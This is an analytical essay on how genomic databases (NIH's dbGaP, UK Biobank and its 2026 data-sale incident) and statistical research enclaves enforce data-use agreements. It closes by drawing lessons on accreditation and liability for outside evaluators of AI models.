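AI developers have enforced access agreements for only a few years, mostly in private. Organisations that share human genetic data have faced similar problems for longer, and some publish what went wrong. A researcher who wants confidential data signs a data-use agreement, a contract that sets out the permitted uses and the researcher's duties. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has used such agreements since 2007 for dbGaP, a database of genetic and health information from many separate studies. UK Biobank, a British charity, has used them since 2012 to share data on 500,000 volunteers.

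### How pooled figures can reveal a participant

Deleting the name from a genome does not make it anonymous. Each person's DNA is unique, apart from that of identical twins, so anyone with a second sample of the person's DNA can match it to the genome. Family-history records can also help identify the person. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* mentions a study that used genealogical databases to link genomes with surnames.

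NIH at first required approval only for individual records in dbGaP. It let anyone download averages across a whole study, such as the frequency of a genetic variant among the study's patients, because these seemed safer. Then *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed how to tell whether a particular person's DNA is part of a mixture.

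Their method looks at many positions in the genome where people commonly differ. At each position it calculates

*D* = |*Y* − *P*| − |*Y* − *M*|

where *Y* is the variant's frequency in the person (0, 0.5 or 1, because people have two copies of most of the genome), *P* is its frequency in a reference population and *M* is its frequency in the mixture. *D* is positive if the person is closer to the mixture than to the reference population.

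Suppose a study has 1,000 participants and a variant's frequency among them is about 30 percent. A participant with two copies of the variant raises that figure by only 0.07 percentage points. Random differences between groups of this size are about one percentage point, so a single position reveals almost nothing. But over hundreds of thousands of positions, the random differences largely cancel out, while the participant's small contributions add up.

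Homer and colleagues detected people who had contributed less than 0.1 percent of the DNA in a mixture. Their method was meant for forensic samples, but it also works on the averages a genetic study publishes. It could reveal that someone was among the patients in a study of bipolar disorder, and therefore had the condition. NIH withdrew the averaged data from public view in 2008 (American Scientist, *DNA Research Commons Scaled Back*). An attacker must already have the person's genetic data from another source, so UK Biobank (2026) considers the practical risk from published averages relatively small.

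### A request to dbGaP from start to finish

Suppose a geneticist wants a dbGaP dataset on heart disease. She describes her planned research and agrees to a code of conduct and to NIH's data-use agreement, called the Data Use Certification. An official with the authority to bind her university also signs, so the university shares responsibility for what she does. The request also names a senior IT director, who vouches that the university can keep the data secure.

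A data access committee at NIH then checks the researcher's plan against the limits set by participants' consent. Some datasets are open to general research, while others are only for non-profit research or for work on a particular disease. If this dataset is limited to heart disease, the committee should reject a plan to study asthma.

After an NIH committee approves her request, a researcher can download the data and share them with staff and trainees under her direct supervision. She may not try to identify participants or give the data to anyone outside the approved request. She must ask the committee before studying a new question, and if she moves to another university, she must close the project and apply again from there. She reports on her work every year and destroys the data when the project ends. She and her university must tell NIH about any violation within 24 hours of identifying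 it.

NIH tightened these rules in January 2025, when it began requiring researchers' institutions to meet NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard for protecting sensitive information on computers outside the government. According to COGR (2024), an association of US research institutions, NIH also requires developers who build tools for its databases to take security training, report violations within 24 hours and send a follow-up report within three business days.

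In April 2025 NIH barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access databases. That December it proposed a new policy for controlled-access data and changes to its genomic rules, and accepted comments until 18 March 2026, according to NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026).

These measures mainly keep outsiders away from the data. They do less to stop an approved researcher from using a heart-disease dataset to study asthma. AMIA (2022), a professional association for medical informatics, had urged NIH to adopt a strong audit policy with civil and criminal penalties for researchers who break the terms.

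### Thirty-eight violations

According to NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*, NIH had approved 42,292 requests for dbGaP data and recorded 38 violations by 1 July 2018, or about one violation for every 1,100 approved requests. The share of researchers who broke the terms may be higher, since one researcher can make several requests and the count includes only violations that NIH knows about. NIH does not appear to have published a later count.

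NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) describes 38 cases in a few lines each. Researchers who received data, or their institutions, were responsible for roughly 18. NIH's software, staff and committees caused about 12. In one of these, a software bug recorded a refusal as an approval, and the researcher downloaded the data. The remaining eight or so began with the scientists who had submitted the data. In one of these, the submitted data included 77 people who had not consented to broad sharing.

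NIH suspended researchers for a fixed period in 14 cases.

| What the researcher did | Cases | Suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Research outside the approved request | 5 | 3 months |
| Research outside the request that also broke the dataset's limits on use | 2 | 6 months |
| Published or presented results before an embargo ended | 3 | 6 months |
| Put data on a sharing site, where three unapproved people downloaded them | 1 | 6 months |
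| Posted information about participants on a public website | 1 | 3 months |
| Uploaded data to a cloud service, without exposing them to outsiders | 1 | 2 months |
| Emailed unencrypted data to other approved researchers | 1 | 1 month |

The penalties for breaking an embargo look harsh in comparison. An embargo gives the scientists who collected the data time to publish first, and NIH acknowledges that breaking one does not affect the protection of participants. Yet the researchers who broke embargoes lost access for twice as long as the researcher who posted participants' information publicly. NIH may have wanted to reassure the scientists whose data it relied on.

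In the best-known embargo case, in 2009, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a study of genes and addiction that used dbGaP data still under embargo, and the authors withdrew the paper. They had permission to use the data, and their only violation was publishing too early. According to an entry in NIH's list that appears to describe this case, NIH suspended the researcher's access to all dbGaP data for six months, had the downloaded data destroyed and asked the researcher's institution for a report. NIH also quickly published an editorial in the same journal warning other dbGaP users about the importance of embargoes. NIH's newer policy for genomic data has no such embargoes.

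Anyone can detect a broken embargo by comparing two dates. Other violations are harder to see, and NIH often depended on researchers to report themselves. In at least four cases, the researcher discovered or reported the problem. NIH learned of a fifth when a trainee who was not yet allowed to present anything asked how to acknowledge a dataset in a conference presentation. NIH does not explain how it found out about most of the researchers who went beyond their approved plans. A scientist who ran a forbidden analysis and never published it would probably not appear in the list.

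Researchers who reported themselves do not seem to have received lighter penalties. One realised that their research went beyond the approved plan, contacted NIH, and lost access for three months. Four others who had done much the same thing received the same suspension, and NIH's descriptions of their cases do not mention self-reporting. A researcher who read the list could reasonably conclude that reporting a violation would not shorten a suspension, although hiding one might have led to a longer suspension.

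NIH's list of cases names no researchers or institutions, so it does little to shame anyone. But outsiders can use it to compare penalties and see which mistakes recur, and they can't do this for AI testers. NIH also records what it changed after each case. For example, after a scientist left an embargo at the system's default of zero months, NIH changed the default to 12 months.

NIH had some success in recalling data. After the mistake involving 77 participants, it contacted the 64 approved users who had downloaded the dataset and confirmed that they had destroyed it, along with any resulting analyses. It could do this because it knew who had downloaded what. But the list does not mention inspecting researchers' computers, so "confirmed" may mean only that the users said so. Their word is probably good enough when they have done nothing wrong and can download a corrected version, but it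 is much weaker assurance when someone wants to keep a copy.

### UK Biobank's contract and its move to a hosted platform

Each research institution signs UK Biobank's standard data-use agreement, the Material Transfer Agreement, which is not negotiable and normally runs for three years. The institution may use the data only for the approved project and may not sell them or pass them on. It must keep them secure, report every year and delete them at the end. UK Biobank also compares publications with the approved plan and checks that the authors include the researchers registered on the project.

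Between 2012 and mid-2024, UK Biobank supplied data to more than 4,000 projects as downloads, which researchers analysed on their own computers. It first removed names, addresses and other direct identifiers. In 2021 it opened a cloud platform to researchers, mainly because whole genome sequences were too large to download. In 2024 it made the platform the default for all its data and marked the original data files as non-downloadable. Projects that already had copies could keep them until their agreements ended.

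Researchers have to export their results from the platform to publish them, but nobody checked the exported files. This left a serious gap because a researcher could alter a table of participants' records, save it as a result and download it, even though the agreement and the training forbade this.

UK Biobank had received warnings. medConfidential (2025), a British group that campaigns for medical privacy, quoted a letter in which some users of the platform (RAP) warned that "a nefarious user could trivially export data from RAP in several different ways". The group's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), written a month before the leak, complained that the platform seemed to have no output checks and added that nobody independent had tested it against the Five Safes, a widely used framework for research on confidential data.

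UK Biobank says that it follows the Five Safes and was already developing an automated check of exported files. It had worked on the specification with outside experts since March 2025, and estimated that checking every file by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. Manual checking would be difficult for a database with tens of thousands of users, but UK Biobank let those users keep exporting unchecked files while it developed the automated check.

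### Disputed uses and data left in public code

In October 2024 *The Guardian* reported that members of a "race science" group had been recorded claiming to have UK Biobank data. UK Biobank called the newspaper's claims unfounded in *A message to our participants* (2024). Other reports concerned insurance companies' use of the data and access for researchers in China. UK Biobank's rules allow commercial and foreign researchers to do health-related research in the public interest, so a participant could object to a use that broke no term of its data-use agreement.

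In March 2026 *The Guardian* reported that researchers had accidentally exposed UK Biobank participants' data online. Journals commonly require researchers to publish their analysis code, and some researchers uploaded data files along with it, mostly to GitHub. UK Biobank acknowledges the problem and says it tries to get such files removed, but anyone can copy a public file before that happens.

The two sides disagree about the risk to participants. UK Biobank knows of no case in 14 years in which anyone identified a participant without the participant's help, and it says the person in *The Guardian*'s example had cooperated. However, someone who identified a participant for blackmail or insurance would have no reason to tell UK Biobank. The charity's own oversight committee found a lack of hard evidence about the risk and recommended outside research that takes newer AI models into account.

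### The sale listings of April 2026

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff examined more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer participants' records. Ian Murray, a government minister, told MPs that at least one of the three datasets appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers (*Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, 2026).

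UK Biobank posed as a buyer to get screenshots from one seller, and a contractor obtained an extract of the data from another. Participants' codes differ from project to project, so they can identify who received the data, like the marks in individually marked copies of a document. UK Biobank could compare the codes in the screenshots and the extract with its records to trace each to the project that had received the data.

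| Listing | Project that had received the data | Explanation given to UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|
| First | Second Xiangya Hospital | A postgraduate used a colleague's login and exported the data |
| Second | Screenshot: Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, working with China-Japan Union Hospital. Dataset: Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital | None that accounts for the screenshot |
| Third | Tongji Hospital | A temporary employee used a registered researcher's account and exported the data |

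In the first and third cases, the person who took the data was not registered with UK Biobank. Only the hospital had signed the agreement. Institutional liability helped here because UK Biobank could demand an explanation from the hospital, which knew its own staff and could lose future access. The lead researcher at each hospital identified the person responsible. Tongji also reported that it had inspected all the storage devices that person had used. Second Xiangya belongs to Central South University, which has its own projects, so UK Biobank said it would also seek assurances from the university.

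The disadvantage is that UK Biobank largely had to believe what the hospitals told it. It acknowledges in its report that it could not independently verify their accounts and does not know who, if anyone, the sellers were working for. The second listing also shows why a match should not be treated as proof of guilt. UK Biobank banned the Beijing hospital and its partner, although the dataset it examined had come from a different project. It says it may reconsider the ban when the investigation ends.

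NIH's country rule would have kept all these hospitals out of dbGaP. It would also have excluded every honest researcher at a Chinese institution, perhaps including the one who warned UK Biobank. UK Biobank's own monitoring had missed the listings, and an independent risk expert who advised the inquiry concluded that the charity might never have learned of them without the warning. Checking exported files would have addressed the method the sellers used, wherever they worked.

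The known penalties are bans on the institutions and, at Second Xiangya and Tongji, the end of existing projects. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data regulator, asked UK Biobank for information to establish whether a third party had committed a criminal offence. UK Biobank's report mentions no claim for damages. An MP quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 23rd April 2026* (2026) responded to the bans by asking "is that it?" and what other sanctions were available. The oversight committee later recommended a review of "more extensive sanctions on researchers".

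UK Biobank's detailed account of the affair, published in June, named the hospitals and included the expert's criticism. The inquiry was not fully independent. UK Biobank's board set it up, and the inquiry's secretary was the charity's general counsel, who was also one of the executives interviewed.

### The copies that remain

Alibaba took down the listings within days and believed that nobody had bought data through them. UK Biobank concluded that the incident had been "contained rapidly". But removing a listing does not delete the seller's files, and UK Biobank's contractor had shown that at least one seller could supply real data. The same MP asked how the charity could rule out further copies, which it could not do.

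medConfidential (2026) went further and wrote of the data, "It has all leaked." The minister's statement supports part of this, since a seller apparently had records on every participant. But the datasets that UK Biobank examined were tables of health and other measurements, and the whole genome sequences have never been downloadable. The group's complaint that the June report plays down the leak is more persuasive. The report stresses the lack of confirmed sales and has little to say about data that may still be circulating.

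Older downloads are a larger problem than the three listings. About 1,500 institutions had been allowed to download data before the platform became the default. By June 2026, some 700 institutions whose agreements had expired had not confirmed deleting their copies. Many may have ignored a reminder or lost track of a researcher who left years ago. About 1,200 projects could still lawfully keep their downloads until their agreements ended, in some cases until April 2027. Lord Vallance, the science minister, told the House of Lords that UK Biobank was contacting all the institutions again "because this is an institutional agreement", according to Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026).

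Participants can't get the data back either. By 22 May, 158 had confirmed that they wanted to withdraw, most of them from all future research. UK Biobank can stop supplying a person's records to researchers, but this doesn't remove a copy in a seller's cloud account.

UK Biobank had much more control over the platform, which it shut down for everyone on 23 April. The shutdown stopped further exports, but it also interrupted running analyses and left researchers worried about theses and grant deadlines. UK Biobank first expected to reopen the platform in early May. By 22 October an independent security firm had approved the platform, but UK Biobank was still waiting for permission from the government and the bodies that supply health records, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites users to discuss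 a staged reopening on 16 December.

The reopening gives UK Biobank leverage over institutions that have not confirmed deletion. In *UKB-RAP*, its chief executive, Rory Collins (2026), announced that only institutions that had met all their obligations, including deleting data from finished projects, would regain access. Researchers would at first be unable to download any results. Staff would later check a limited number of files by hand, until an automated system took over in 2027. Collins also warned that anyone who posted participants' data with their code would face sanctions for a material breach of the agreement.

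A university with ten active projects has a strong reason to comply with a request to find and delete its old files, while an institution that finished its only project in 2019 has almost nothing to lose by ignoring it. UK Biobank's agreement allows it to audit such institutions, and it now plans to do so where it considers the risk greatest. An auditor can search a university's servers, but is unlikely to find a copy on a former student's laptop.

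## Access to confidential official statistics

UK Biobank can't be sure that institutions have deleted the data they downloaded. National statistical offices largely avoid this problem with their most sensitive records, such as tax data and business surveys, because they never hand over a copy. Researchers analyse the records in a controlled environment called a research enclave, and can take out only results that have been checked.

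### The Five Safes

Many enclaves follow the Five Safes, a framework that breaks the decision to grant access into five questions. It began in 2003 as a description of a secure laboratory at the UK Office for National Statistics (ONS) (Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, *Five Safes*, 2016).

| Dimension | Question | How ONS's research service answers it today |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this use of the data appropriate? | Research must serve the public interest and pass an ethics assessment |
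| Safe people | Will the researchers use the data appropriately? | Researchers need relevant skills and must pass a test |
| Safe data | Could the data themselves identify someone? | Researchers see records without direct identifiers |
| Safe settings | Does the facility limit unauthorised use? | The data stay inside a monitored system |
| Safe outputs | Could the results reveal confidential information? | Staff check results before they leave |

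"Safe" is a matter of degree here. An office answers each question separately, then judges whether the answers together give enough protection. For example, whether cancer research is a proper use of a dataset should not depend on how secure the laboratory is, but the office should still refuse access if no secure laboratory exists. Strong controls in one area can make up for weak ones in another. An office that publishes a file online cannot control who uses it or why, so it has to remove almost all identifying detail. An office that runs an enclave controls who uses the data and in what setting, so it can leave in more of the detail researchers need.

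Health organisations and private companies have since adopted the framework, according to Ritchie's *The 'Five Safes'*. The framework sets no minimum standard for any of the five questions, so two organisations can both follow it and offer very different protection. UK Biobank says it follows the framework, but it left exported files unchecked.

### A project at the Office for National Statistics

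Researchers need accreditation to use the Secure Research Service run by the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS). For full accreditation, ONS asks for a degree with a substantial amount of mathematics or statistics, or three years of quantitative research experience. Applicants must also take a free training course, pass a test and accept a declaration that commits them to protecting the data. Full accreditation lasts five years, and researchers' names normally go on a public register. Less qualified researchers can get provisional accreditation, but only if a fully accredited researcher at the same organisation supervises them and accepts responsibility for any breach.

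Her project needs separate approval. Reviewers assess whether it is feasible and ethical, the data owners decide whether to allow it, and the UK Statistics Authority accredits it. According to ONS, approval took a median of 50 working days in the year to September 2026, including the time researchers spent answering queries. Getting the data then took a median of another 17 working days. Some projects took much longer, which raised the averages to 56 and 33 working days, or about four months in total.

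Once the economist has access, she can log in from a safe room at an ONS office or from a SafePod, a small secure room usually found at a university. She can also work from her own office or home if her university has an agreement with ONS and the data owners permit it. If she works from home, she must do so at the address she registered and may use her phone only to receive login codes. ONS's *Accessing the Secure Research Service* rules out access from abroad "in all circumstances". ONS monitors the service continuously and can suspend anyone who connects in a way it does not allow.

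Researchers cannot download the data. To use a table in a paper, they must submit it to staff at the Office for National Statistics (ONS), who check whether it could reveal anything about a person or firm. In an undated notice in *Service updates*, ONS asked researchers to allow at least 10 working days and said recent clearances had taken closer to 15. Researchers may use machine learning to produce tables and charts, but they cannot export the trained model, presumably because it can memorise some of the records it learned from.

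### A US research data center

The US Census Bureau runs a network of Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDCs) with universities and other partners. An economist who wants to work in one applies for Special Sworn Status, which exposes her to the same legal penalties as the Bureau's employees. The Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* requires fingerprints, a notarised document and a background check that covers her past homes, jobs and foreign travel. A federal security agency then interviews her in person. She must also have lived in the United States for at least three of the past five years.

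Nobody has a right to this status, according to FSRDC's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026). The Bureau grants it only for projects that it expects to benefit its own data programmes.

The laboratory's terminals have no hard drives and connect to the Bureau's servers. The economist may not bring in a laptop or a memory stick, go online, or open the door for a colleague who has forgotten his badge. Her handwritten notes must stay inside. Until the Bureau clears a result, she may not discuss it outside a secure facility, even with a teammate who has the same status. She must keep the underlying records secret for the rest of her life. The Census Bureau now allows remote access to most of its own data, though researchers still need an approved project and sworn status.

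Clearing a typical set of results takes at least six weeks. If a researcher needs something sooner for a conference, she can ask to release only whether each effect is positive or negative and whether it is statistically significant. The Bureau also refuses to release results outside the project's approved topic, so the final check helps enforce the limit on what the data may be used for, which is otherwise hard to monitor. A researcher could still run a forbidden analysis, but could not take the results out unless the checkers missed the problem.

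### How two harmless tables can reveal a secret

Suppose a researcher's first table shows that 12 firms in an industry have total sales of 480 million dollars. A second table leaves out the only firm in one state and shows total sales of 410 million for the other 11. Both tables would pass a rule requiring at least 10 firms. But anyone who has both can subtract one total from the other, which statisticians call differencing, and learn that the omitted firm's sales are 70 million.

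FSRDC prevents this by requiring researchers to report the size of every implicit sample, meaning any group that a reader can work out by comparing results. Each implicit sample has to meet the usual minimum size. Here the implicit sample is a single firm, so the checkers would not release both tables. The Bureau also tracks a project's output over time, so the researcher could not avoid closer review by splitting the results across several requests. The rule would be harder to apply if two unconnected projects each released one of the tables, because neither researcher would know about the other's table.

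A table can also be unsafe on its own. Suppose one of the 12 firms has sales of 300 million, another has 150 million and the remaining ten have 30 million between them. The second-largest firm can subtract its own 150 million from the total of 480 million and conclude that its main rival sold at most 330 million, which is 10 percent above the true figure. The *p*-percent rule blocks a table if the second-largest firm can estimate the largest firm's figure to within *p* percent, so this table would fail with *p* set at 15. A related rule blocks a table if the few largest firms account for too much of the total, and here the top two account for 94 percent.

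The Census Bureau keeps some of its exact limits secret and treats revealing them as a disclosure. It doesn't explain why in the handbook, but an outsider who knew the limits might be able to narrow down a hidden figure.

Counts of people need similar care. Suppose a table shows 40, 25 and 4 pupils in three categories, with a total of 69. Hiding the 4 doesn't protect it if the total remains, since 69 − 40 − 25 = 4. The Department for Education's *Statistical Disclosure Control Policy for DfE data* (2026), which ONS applies to English education records, tells researchers to reduce the total to 65. For data on vulnerable children, they may have to hide the next-smallest figure as well. If the total stays at 69, a reader can then work out only that the two hidden figures add up to 29.

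ONS's checkers use a default minimum count of 10 but can make exceptions. A researcher who needs to publish a smaller count can argue that it reveals nothing about anyone, and the data owner can agree. Desai and colleagues prefer this approach to fixed rules, which block harmless results and let through some harmful ones that meet the minimum. However, this approach requires checkers who understand the statistics and researchers who know when an exception is reasonable.

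### Data that leave the agency

Some agencies hand over confidential data under a licence. The US National Center for Education Statistics has long lent detailed survey records to universities this way. The university keeps the records on an offline computer in a locked room, and everyone who uses them signs a notarised affidavit. Inspectors can visit without notice. They can easily see whether the computer is online or someone has left the door open, but they are much less likely to find a copy that a researcher took home months earlier.

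The European Union uses both methods. Under a 2013 regulation, its statistical office, Eurostat, first recognises a research organisation, which signs a confidentiality undertaking. Eurostat then assesses each research proposal, and the national offices that supplied the data must also approve it. Researchers can analyse less detailed "scientific-use files" at their own organisation, but they must use a secure facility for the more detailed "secure-use files".

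Eurostat cannot check every table researchers make from a scientific-use file, so it sends them guidance on matters such as minimum counts. Desai and colleagues doubted that researchers read the older guidance very closely. In 2015 Eurostat wrote a new guide that relies more on encouraging cooperation than on deterrence.

Strict licence terms can also lead to strange workarounds. Desai and colleagues recall a project whose researchers had to keep a file on one restricted server and destroy every copy at the end, including backups. Because the server made a backup every night, the researchers had to upload the file every morning and remove it every evening, which gave them a new chance to make a mistake each day.

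### Criminal penalties

Researchers who reveal confidential records can go to prison, at least on paper.

| Law | What it punishes | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| UK Digital Economy Act 2017 | Knowingly or recklessly disclosing identifiable information received for research | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |
| Title 13 of the US Code | Disclosure of confidential census information by sworn staff, including researchers | Five years in prison, a fine of $5,000, or both |
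| US Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) | Wilful disclosure, by employees or sworn agents, of information collected only for statistics | Five years in prison, a fine of $250,000, or both |

The Census Bureau tells researchers that the maximum fine under Title 13 of the U.S. Code is $250,000. *Title 13* itself still sets a maximum of $5,000, but a general sentencing law allows fines of up to $250,000 for federal felonies.

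The *Digital Economy Act 2017* has exceptions for court orders, criminal investigations, whistleblowing that employment law protects, and journalism in the public interest. These exceptions do not cover information from the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs. For this information, prosecutors do not have to prove that a researcher knew the disclosure was illegal or was reckless about whether it was, but a researcher who reasonably believed it was lawful has a defence.

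An older British law, the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007, also allows up to two years in prison for disclosing personal information held by ONS. The UK Data Service's *Licence compliance policy* (2026) warns researchers that ONS has promised always to seek prosecution under that Act. The exceptions are for people who disclosed something by accident and reported it themselves, and for those who clearly had reason to believe that the disclosure was lawful. (The UK Data Service is a publicly funded archive that gives researchers access to ONS surveys and other social data.)

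These threats do not seem to have led to prosecutions. Desai and colleagues wrote in 2016 that, to their knowledge, no national statistical office had ever pursued a criminal case against a researcher for misusing data. They wrote before the Digital Economy Act and do not describe a search of court records. But they had worked with many of the people who run these services, and in such a small field they would probably have heard of a researcher's trial.

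### Bans on researchers and their institutions

The penalties that agencies can impose themselves are more credible. British data services have published policies on them since at least 2015, when a network for research on government records warned that a breach might be penalised (ADRN, 2015). The UK Data Service's current policy allows penalties against a researcher's institution as well as the researcher, and it involves the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), which funds much of Britain's social science. The table gives examples from the policy.

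| Violation | Penalty for the researcher | Penalty for the institution |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing the most sensitive data with unauthorised people | Permanent loss of ESRC data services and funding | Five years without either |
| Trying to identify people in less sensitive, downloadable data | Permanent loss of ESRC data services and funding | One year without data services, five without funding |
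| Breaking the security rules of the service's enclave | Temporary or permanent suspension, up to five years without funding | One year without either |
| Sharing less sensitive data with unauthorised people | Temporary or permanent suspension | None listed |

A university that could lose research funding for five years because of one employee has a strong reason to supervise its staff, but also a reason to keep quiet about a breach that nobody else has noticed. The policy partly addresses this by offering lighter penalties to researchers who report an accidental violation and promptly correct it. Researchers can appeal, though the service's director may increase a penalty as well as reduce it.

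The Census Bureau treats breaking its clearance procedure differently from revealing confidential information. Suppose a researcher emails a colleague an average that the Bureau has not cleared but would have approved. For a first offence, the Bureau suspends her for a period it chooses and sends her a warning letter, usually with a copy to her dean or head of department. It may omit the copy if the disclosure was accidental, especially if the researcher reported it herself. A second offence brings a one-year ban on applying for new projects, and a third brings a lifetime ban. If the result did reveal confidential information, the Bureau immediately suspends her sworn status and may refer the case for prosecution. When a researcher denies a breach of this kind, the Bureau consults the director of a data center that was not involved.

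Unlike NIH's list of violations, neither the UK Data Service's policy nor the Census Bureau's handbook gives the number of breaches or the penalties that followed.

### Mistakes, shortcuts and malice

According to Desai and colleagues, most misuse of research data by academics comes from mistakes. The next most common cause is researchers deliberately ignoring a rule because it is inconvenient, with no wish to identify anyone. For instance, someone who finds the system hard to use may be tempted to let an unapproved colleague help. In *Using pedagogical and psychological insights to train analysts using confidential data*, Green and Ritchie (2023) call the risk of malicious misuse by genuine researchers "vanishingly small".

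These conclusions come from people with long experience of such services, who give no counts of each kind of breach. Malicious researchers would also try harder than careless ones to avoid discovery, so known cases probably understate how common malice is. The conclusions apply only to genuine researchers, but in at least two of the three UK Biobank listings, the person who took the data was using a researcher's account without being registered.

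If most violations are mistakes or shortcuts, threatening researchers with prison is a poor way to prevent them. Green and Ritchie describe the traditional message of security training as "Be grateful, be careful, or you'll go to jail". They argue that this message treats researchers as suspects and makes them less interested in learning. In *Teaching researchers about data protection law*, Green, Ritchie and Tilbrook call such teaching "a terrible idea".

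In 2017 ONS commissioned Green and Ritchie to design a different course, which is now compulsory for users of ONS's service and several other British enclaves. It begins with a quiz in which many questions have several plausible answers, so that researchers have to argue about them. Later they imagine that they own the data and discuss what would worry them. In another exercise, they choose colleagues for a confidential project from a set of cards. One card is labelled only "Professor" and another only "PhD student", so the sensible answer to both is "unsure". Civil servants tend to trust the professor, while academics are more doubtful and, when pressed, tend to trust the student.

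Some trainers adopted the new style, but Green and Ritchie met continual resistance. Many trainers were junior staff, and some did not feel able to argue with senior academics. One asked, "why can't we just tell them what the rule is?" Trainers invariably turned activities back into traditional exercises with right and wrong answers.

Green and Ritchie consider the course highly successful, and organisations in other countries have copied parts of it. Proving that the course reduces breaches would be difficult, because breaches are rare. ONS's *The future of the Secure Research Service* put the number of active researchers at about 1,500. If 1 in 250 broke a serious rule each year, there would be six breaches a year on average. Better training that halved the rate would reduce the average to three, but even if training had no effect, there would be three or fewer breaches in about 15 percent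 of years.

Penalties are still necessary when researchers have been trained. Desai and colleagues report that researchers take the loss of data or funding, or a disciplinary hearing, much more seriously than the remote threat of prosecution.

### Cost, delay and researchers abroad

Enclaves are expensive because staff must vet each project and check each result, whereas an anonymised file costs an office almost nothing to share with more users once it is published. Some American researchers whose institutions do not belong to the network have to pay for a seat. Desai and colleagues argue that good training saves money because researchers submit cleaner results. They cite a comparison in which the first service to use flexible output checks cost about a tenth as much to run as similar European systems and supported more researchers. Ritchie has long promoted this approach, so an independent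 comparison would be more convincing.

Delay harms research, since a student with a three-year grant may spend four months waiting for data and then six weeks waiting for each set of results. It can also weaken security, because frustrated researchers look for ways around the rules. Remote access removes some of the frustration, and the Census Bureau's faster route for basic findings helps people with a conference deadline, but neither shortens the initial approval. Desai and colleagues point out that public bodies rarely count what society loses when useful research never happens, so an office can appear careful just because it is slow.

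The restrictions on foreign access are the hardest to justify as judgements of individual researchers. The US residence rule would shut out a respected French economist who has just moved to Chicago, and ONS's ban on access from abroad applies even to a British researcher visiting Paris for a week. There are practical reasons for both rules. American investigators can check a person's recent history more easily if the person spent much of it in the United States, and British authorities would struggle to act against someone who photographed the data on their screen while abroad.

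Researchers abroad have some ways around these limits. ONS does not list nationality among its accreditation criteria, so a foreign researcher who meets them could travel to Britain and book a SafePod. In the United States, a foreign economist can work with a sworn American colleague who runs the analysis and shares only the cleared results. This protects the data, but the foreign economist cannot examine the records or notice an error in how the colleague used them.

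## What AI access agreements could borrow from the two data systems

The table compares AI access agreements with the two older systems. Its AI column is based on the few terms and incidents that have become public.

| | AI access | Genomics | Official statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The evaluation organisation or an individual tester | The institution; at NIH, the researcher too | Each researcher; often the institution too |
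| Who is liable | Whoever signed, on mostly secret terms | Mainly the institution | The researcher personally; in Britain, sometimes the institution |
| Where the work happens | On the developer's servers, often with the tester's own sandbox; sometimes in the developer's offices | On the institution's computers (dbGaP) or a hosted platform (UK Biobank) | In a research enclave; on university computers for some lent files |
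| Who checks outputs | The developer | Nobody before they leave, though UK Biobank plans to start | Agency staff |
| How violations come to light | Leakers' announcements, journalists, searches of logs, security alarms | Self-reports, tip-offs, publication dates | Output checks, monitoring, inspections, self-reports |
| Range of penalties | Loss of access; in theory, a lawsuit | Suspension for one to six months (NIH); bans on institutions (UK Biobank) | Warning letter to lifetime ban; in theory, prison |
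| Are violations published? | No regular record | NIH's anonymous list, up to 2018; UK Biobank's report on the 2026 sale listings | Penalty rules, but not cases |
| Is there an appeal? | None in the published terms | None in the published cases | Yes, at the UK Data Service |

The official statistics column looks the most complete, but AI developers and evaluators can't simply copy it. NIH and ONS protect patients, taxpayers and firms whose records reveal nothing embarrassing about NIH or ONS. AI access agreements largely protect the company being tested, so a rule that keeps a training method secret can also hide a dangerous test result. Whether a borrowed rule would do more good than harm therefore depends heavily on who applies it.

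### Signatures and accreditation

When UK Biobank's data appeared for sale, UK Biobank could demand explanations from the hospitals that had signed for the data. AI developers already have similar leverage over evaluation firms, but less over freelance red teamers and workers hired through several layers of contractors. A university could sign for its academics, and a vendor's head of security could vouch for its systems, as an IT director does in a dbGaP request.

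Institutions make good guarantors when they have more to lose than one project. A university does, but a six-person evaluation firm might close instead of accepting the penalty. Heavy liability could also drive away good evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors have far less money than developers and may rationally decline to examine the riskiest systems for fear of a lawsuit. A cap on damages would help. Requiring an institution to sign would also exclude unaffiliated artists and freelancers, so developers would need another route for them, probably with more limited access.

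Accreditation valid across companies would avoid repeated vetting. If six developers each vet the same ten evaluators, they carry out 60 checks, but only ten would be needed if all six accepted the same certificate. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a basic qualification with endorsements for specialties such as biosecurity. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies, that could fine auditors or revoke their credentials. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that one organisation both accredit and fund evaluators.

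Security would have to be part of the qualification. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recommends assessing every evaluator's security before granting access. The report, written for the British defence think tank RUSI with Google's support, drew on 39 experts. It found no shared international standard for outside access in May 2026 and described developers' access decisions as ad hoc.

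An accreditor of AI evaluators could not grant access as ONS can, because it would not control the models. Its certificate could still spare evaluators repeated checks, and losing it could end an evaluator's work with every developer at once. A developer that controlled accreditation could use this threat against a critic, so the accreditor would have to be independent of the developers.

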